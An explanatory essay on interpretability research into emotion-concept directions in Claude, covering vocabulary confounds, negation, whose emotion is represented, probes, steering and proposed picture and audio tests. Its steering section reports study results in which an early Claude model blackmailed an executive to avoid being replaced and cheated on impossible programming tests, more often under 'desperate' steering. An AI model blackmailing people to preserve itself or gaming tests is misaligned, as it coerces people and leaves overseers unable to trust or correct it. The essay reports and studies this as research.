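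These results show that success on new stories without emotion words is weak evidence that Claude's directions track more than vocabulary. They don't show that the directions track only vocabulary, since Barenholtz didn't measure Claude's activations. Sofroniew and colleagues are also cautious about their finding that similar emotions have similar directions, because they expect that simple word vectors might show much the same structure.

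A stronger test changes only a number. The researchers replaced X in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" with doses from safe to dangerous. As the dose rose, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less so. The emotional vocabulary is the same at every dose, so the model must be combining the number with the name of the drug, unless the directions just respond to large numbers. A sentence about walking 8,000 steps would be a good control for that. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't reproduce this kind of result, and thinks this test and the steering experiments are the most likely to provide evidence about the model itself.

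In another version, the user says they feel great, have taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, and want help getting more. The early layers showed no clear difference in the "terrified" direction at the digit that distinguishes the two doses. In later layers, the direction was more active for the higher dose, even on the user's own words. The user expresses no fear, so the direction can't be following the speaker's stated emotion. It seems to represent that the situation is frightening, whether or not anyone in it is frightened.

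Early and late layers also respond differently to negation. In early layers, the emotion word activated the matching direction whether the user wrote about feeling the emotion or not feeling it. By the late layers, the activation had dropped almost to zero in the negated version. Early layers still carried some information about negation, since they already distinguished the two versions at the word "now", which ended the user's statement. At the colon before the reply, the difference appeared only in later layers.

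Context can also affect how a model represents later words that are neutral or cheerful. The researchers compared two messages about a ten-year marriage, one saying things had been "really hard" lately and the other "really good". Both continued with the same sentence about an anniversary party. Early layers differed mainly at "hard" and "good", while late layers still differed during the shared sentence. Measuring only early layers would therefore find directions that respond to emotional words, while measuring only late layers might miss how much the model relies on those words at first.

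### Whose emotion the model represents

To separate the user's emotion from Claude's, the researchers wrote eight user messages likely to get a reply with a different emotional tone from the message itself. In one, a user plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep, to save money on a hotel. Each message ends with "What do you think?" Across the emotion directions, scores near the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with scores at the colon before Claude's reply.

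The researchers then had Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply. The average scores in the reply correlated at 0.87 with the scores at the colon and at 0.59 with the scores at the full stop just before "What do you think?". The same directions therefore seem to represent the user's emotion during the user's message and the emotion of the coming reply once it is Claude's turn.

The researchers chose the eight messages because the two emotions should differ in them, so the 0.11 doesn't measure how often they differ in ordinary conversation. The colon is also closer to the reply than the full stop is, and scores on almost any direction may be more similar at nearby positions. Repeating the comparison with directions for topics unrelated to emotion would show how much this closeness matters.

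The three correlations are also only just compatible with each other. If U, A and R are the scores for the user's message, the colon and the reply, then

r_UR ≤ r_UA r_AR + √((1 − r_UA²)(1 − r_AR²)) = 0.11 × 0.87 + √(0.988 × 0.243) ≈ 0.59.

The reported 0.59 is right at this limit, so the reply's scores would have to be almost exactly a weighted sum of the other two. It seems more likely that the researchers calculated the 0.11 from a different selection of directions or a slightly different token.

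In a more specific test, the researchers wrote 16 texts about two people with different emotions. Each text first describes what they feel and then mentions both again, along the lines of "Anna is calm but Ben is furious. I'll ask her to phone him." In later layers, the direction for a person's emotion became active again at words that referred to that person, such as "her", even though these words have no emotional meaning, while the direction for the other person's emotion stayed low.

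This is better evidence that the model connects emotions with people than a high score anywhere in the first sentence. Averaged word vectors couldn't do this, because swapping "Anna" and "Ben" in the first sentence leaves the average unchanged. But the first sentence names both emotions, so the model may be retrieving the word "calm" along with the person. Describing the emotions instead ("Anna is humming over her tea, but Ben has just kicked a door") would test whether the concept returns without the word.

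### Present-speaker and other-speaker directions

In a conversation, two speakers' emotions can vary independently. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each speaker, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. For every emotion, they then built four directions, one for each combination of whose emotion they used as the label and whose words they measured.

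| | Label: the human's emotion | Label: the assistant's emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Measured on the human's words | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Measured on the assistant's words | Other speaker | Present speaker |

If the model represented anger the same way no matter who was angry, all four anger directions would be similar. If it had one direction for an angry human and another for an angry assistant, the two directions in each column would match. If it distinguished the current speaker's anger from the other party's, the two directions along each diagonal would match.

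Random pairing allows the comparison to separate these possibilities. Suppose that the activation on the human's words is the sum of a part p for the speaker's emotion and a part o for the other person's:

h = p_(human's emotion) + o_(assistant's emotion).

In dialogues where the human is angry, the assistant's emotions vary just as they do in the rest of the set. Subtracting the overall average activation from the average for these dialogues therefore removes the contribution of the assistant's emotion and leaves the direction for the anger of the speaker, here the human. Grouping the same activations by the assistant's emotion instead gives the direction for the other party's anger.

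The direction for the human's anger on the human's words was very similar to the direction for the assistant's anger on the assistant's words. The direction for the human's anger on the assistant's words also matched the one for the assistant's anger on the human's words. But the directions for the present speaker's anger were nearly at right angles to those for the other speaker's anger. Unrelated directions in such a large space are usually nearly at right angles, so the close match between directions from different characters is stronger evidence.

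The roles don't seem to be specific to the human or the assistant. The researchers got very similar directions when they replaced the labels with "Person 1" and "Person 2", and when they presented the dialogue as a story told by Claude. The directions from the original stories were also closer to the present-speaker directions than to the other-speaker ones. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes these representations as "relationally indexed", meaning they depend on a person's role in the exchange.

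However, vocabulary could produce the same pattern. People express anger in similar words whether the script calls them "Human" or "Assistant", so the two present-speaker directions would match. They also respond to someone else's anger in similar words, such as "I understand why you're upset", so the two other-speaker directions would match too. Because the words for expressing anger differ from the words for responding to it, the present-speaker directions could be far from the other-speaker directions. Computing Barenholtz's averaged word vectors separately for each speaker's turns would show how much of the pattern they reproduce.

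Giving two dialogues the same reply could rule out the reply's vocabulary as the explanation. One dialogue might begin with a customer shouting about a late parcel and the other with a customer delighted that it came early. In both, the assistant replies, "Thank you for telling me. The parcel number is 4172." If the direction for the other speaker's anger is more active on these words in the first dialogue, the vocabulary can't explain the difference.

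It is also unclear whether an other-speaker direction represents what the other person feels or how the present speaker reacts. The present-speaker emotions closest to the other person's anger were "sorry" (cosine similarity 0.355), "guilty" (0.338) and "docile" (0.332). Those closest to the other person's fear included "valiant" and "vigilant", but also "afraid". When a user wrote only "Hi, Claude", steering with the direction for another person's fear produced reassurance, while the direction for the present speaker's fear produced a plea for help. Some other outputs made little sense. Steering with the direction for another person's surprise, for example, made Claude welcome the user to a luxury car dealership.

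Random pairing should have prevented typical reactions from becoming part of the directions. But Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have written some expected pairs, such as anger and guilt, more convincingly than unusual ones. A researcher could check this by having independent readers rate both speakers' emotions, then keep only the dialogues in which the readers recognize both intended emotions.

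### Local and lasting representations

The emotion directions in Claude mostly represent the emotion that matters for the current or next few words, which Sofroniew and colleagues call a local representation. A person who receives terrible news at breakfast may still be sad at lunch while discussing something unrelated, but the directions mostly don't persist in this way. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the study, gives the example of Claude writing a story, where the directions follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own response at the end.

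The researchers also looked for a lasting representation that would stay active throughout a speaker's words, even when the speaker was hiding an emotion or talking about something else. They wrote introductions that stated how a character felt, followed by speech of five kinds. They trained a logistic regression probe on activations from that speech to identify which of 15 emotions the character felt. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

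| What the character does | Accuracy on held-out examples |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Tells a story involving a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

Despite these figures, the researchers declined to treat the probe as evidence of a lasting emotional state. When they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the scores were very low overall, and the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. They suspected that the probe had learned peculiarities of the training examples rather than the character's private emotion.

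Some of those peculiarities may have come from how the researchers made the dialogues. In the neutral-topic condition, which had by far the lowest accuracy, they only added an introduction to existing dialogues, so the emotion couldn't affect the wording. In the other four, they told a model the emotion before it wrote the character's speech, so the emotion could have influenced the wording. In two of these, where the character hid the emotion or discussed someone else's, they told the model not to reveal the character's own emotion, but small traces could have remained.

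The 38.6% is still well above chance and needs another explanation. The introductions stated the emotion explicitly, so attention heads could have carried that word forward to the neutral conversation. To test this, a researcher could compare an introduction that says "Cameron is furious" with one that says "Cameron was furious yesterday but has calmed down". Both contain "furious", but only the first describes a current emotion. Introductions that describe the emotion without naming it would test whether the probe depends on the word.

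Claude may still keep track of a character's emotions despite the negative result. The model may store an emotion at the positions where the text describes it and use attention to retrieve it when the character comes up again, as seems to happen when "her" refers back to a calm friend. The information would then last through the conversation without appearing in the activations at every token. Sofroniew and colleagues also leave open the possibility that a lasting state exists in a nonlinear form their probe couldn't read.

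Another attempt to find hidden emotions shows how a label can mislead. The researchers built directions from dialogues in which a character felt one emotion and displayed another. They could have called one direction "hidden anger", but the passages that activated it most included people saying "I am not angry" or "it's okay" in situations where they might well have been angry. Steering with the hidden-fear direction made a character whose life was in danger say, "I'm not afraid. I'm a man."

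The probes were trained on what characters secretly feel but had learned something closer to how people deny a feeling, so the researchers called these "emotion deflection" directions. The anger deflection direction was active in Claude's calm replies to insults, while the ordinary anger direction was not. The deflection direction was inactive when users reported injustices and Claude openly expressed disapproval.

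### What steering adds

Steering with the emotion directions changes what Claude does. In one simulated scenario, Claude plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" direction at a strength of 0.05 times the typical length of an activation raised this to 72%, while adding "calm" at the same strength lowered it to 0%. On programming tasks with impossible tests, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to 70% as the strength of "desperate" went from −0.1 to +0.1.

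But this doesn't show whose desperation the direction represents. In the blackmail scenario, the direction was active both while Claude read the executive's pleas for secrecy and while Claude considered its options. The researchers steered the model throughout the evaluation. Steering only while Claude reads the emails in one set of runs, and only while it reasons in another, would help separate the effect of representing the executive as desperate from the effect of writing a desperate character.

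The same directions influence descriptions of other people. When Claude continued "He feels", adding an emotion direction made the matching emotion word more likely. The effect was similar after "I feel", although related emotions often became more likely as well. This suggests that the directions represent emotion concepts the model can apply to different people. *Functional Emotion Without Character* interprets the study as evidence for emotion concepts, not for complete artificial emotions, and Sofroniew and colleagues say their findings don't imply subjective experience.

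### Testing a pictured speaker

Pictures provide two ways to identify a speaker, because a person can appear in the picture or have a quotation credited to them. The person shown is usually also the person credited, so ordinary pictures can't reveal which one the model associates with an emotion. A crossed design can separate them using two invented people, Anna and Ben:

1. Show one picture of each person with a neutral expression, labelled with that person's name.
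2. Show a new neutral picture of either Anna or Ben beside a printed line.
3. Make the line either angry ("You had no right to sell my car") or calm ("You had every right to sell my car"), and credit it to either Anna or Ben.
4. Follow the picture with a typed sentence such as "Tomorrow Anna will meet Ben", and measure the anger direction at each name. Reverse the order of the names in half of the items.

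This makes eight versions for each pair of people. Measuring at typed names means that a direction found in text needs no correction for the difference between image and text activations. The table gives invented scores at "Anna" after the angry line. After the calm line, every score would be 1.

| Person shown | Person credited | Direction follows any angry words | Direction follows the credited person | Direction follows the person shown |
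|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Anna | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Anna | Ben | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Ben | Anna | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | Ben | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Both the credited speaker and the person pictured may influence a real model. If the scores from top to bottom were 5, 2, 4 and 1, crediting the line to Anna would raise the score at her name by (5 + 4)/2 − (2 + 1)/2 = 3. Showing her would raise it by (5 + 2)/2 − (4 + 1)/2 = 1. The model would then associate the anger mostly with the person credited and partly with the person pictured beside the words.

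The researcher should first check that the model can answer who is in the picture and who said the line. If it can't tell Anna from Ben, equal scores at their names mean little. Famous people are a poor choice because the model may already associate them with certain emotions or subjects. An image encoder can even have units for particular people, such as CLIP's neuron for Donald Trump. The researcher should vary the faces and names across items and keep some faces for the final test.

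The first version keeps every expression neutral so that the anger can come only from the words. A second version could show both people in the same picture, one scowling and the other smiling, and then swap their expressions, so that both pictures contain the same amount of anger. If the anger direction is active at "Anna" only when she is scowling, the model has connected the expression with the person. Mirror images of both pictures would control for a preference for the left or right side.

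### Testing a recorded speaker

In a recording, the voice and the words may belong to different people. Ben might read out a letter from Anna, for example, and either of them could be angry. After short, neutral clips to introduce both voices, the test could include:

- Ben reading Anna's angry letter in a flat voice
- Ben reading Anna's calm letter in an angry voice
- Anna reading the same letters in the same two ways
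- all four recordings again, with an introduction that credits the letter to Ben

The researcher then measures how active the anger direction is when a typed sentence mentions each person. In the first recording, a model that tracks the author's emotion should associate anger with Anna. In the second, the letter is calm but the voice is angry, which gives some reason to associate anger with Ben. A direction that is equally active at both names may represent that the recording involves anger without representing who is angry. The complete test should also include readings in which the words and tone agree, and both actors should record every version.

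A recording played to a voice assistant may contain the user's own speech or someone else's. The researcher could play the same angry clip after either "This is me talking" or "This is a voicemail from my landlord". The assistant should respond to an angry user in the first case, and to a user who has received an angry message in the second. If the other-speaker anger direction is equally active before both replies, it doesn't distinguish the user from the landlord.

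Anthropic's dialogues had only two speakers, so they don't show how a model would represent the emotions of three. The model might use one other-speaker direction for everyone who isn't speaking and rely on attention to recall who feels what. Or it might have separate directions for the person it is addressing and for people outside the conversation. Text dialogues with three randomly assigned emotions could test this before pictures or voices introduce other differences.

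The same materials can test whether the model keeps representing an emotion after the moment that shows it. In the first panel of a comic, Anna shouts at Ben, and in the second she asks him what time the train leaves. In the comparison version, she gives him a friendly greeting in the first panel, and the second is identical. If activation along the anger direction differs between the versions throughout the second panel, the model has carried Anna's anger forward. If the difference disappears there but returns when a typed question mentions Anna, the model has probably retrieved her anger from the first panel. The same test works with audio if an identical clip about the train follows either an angry clip or a friendly one.
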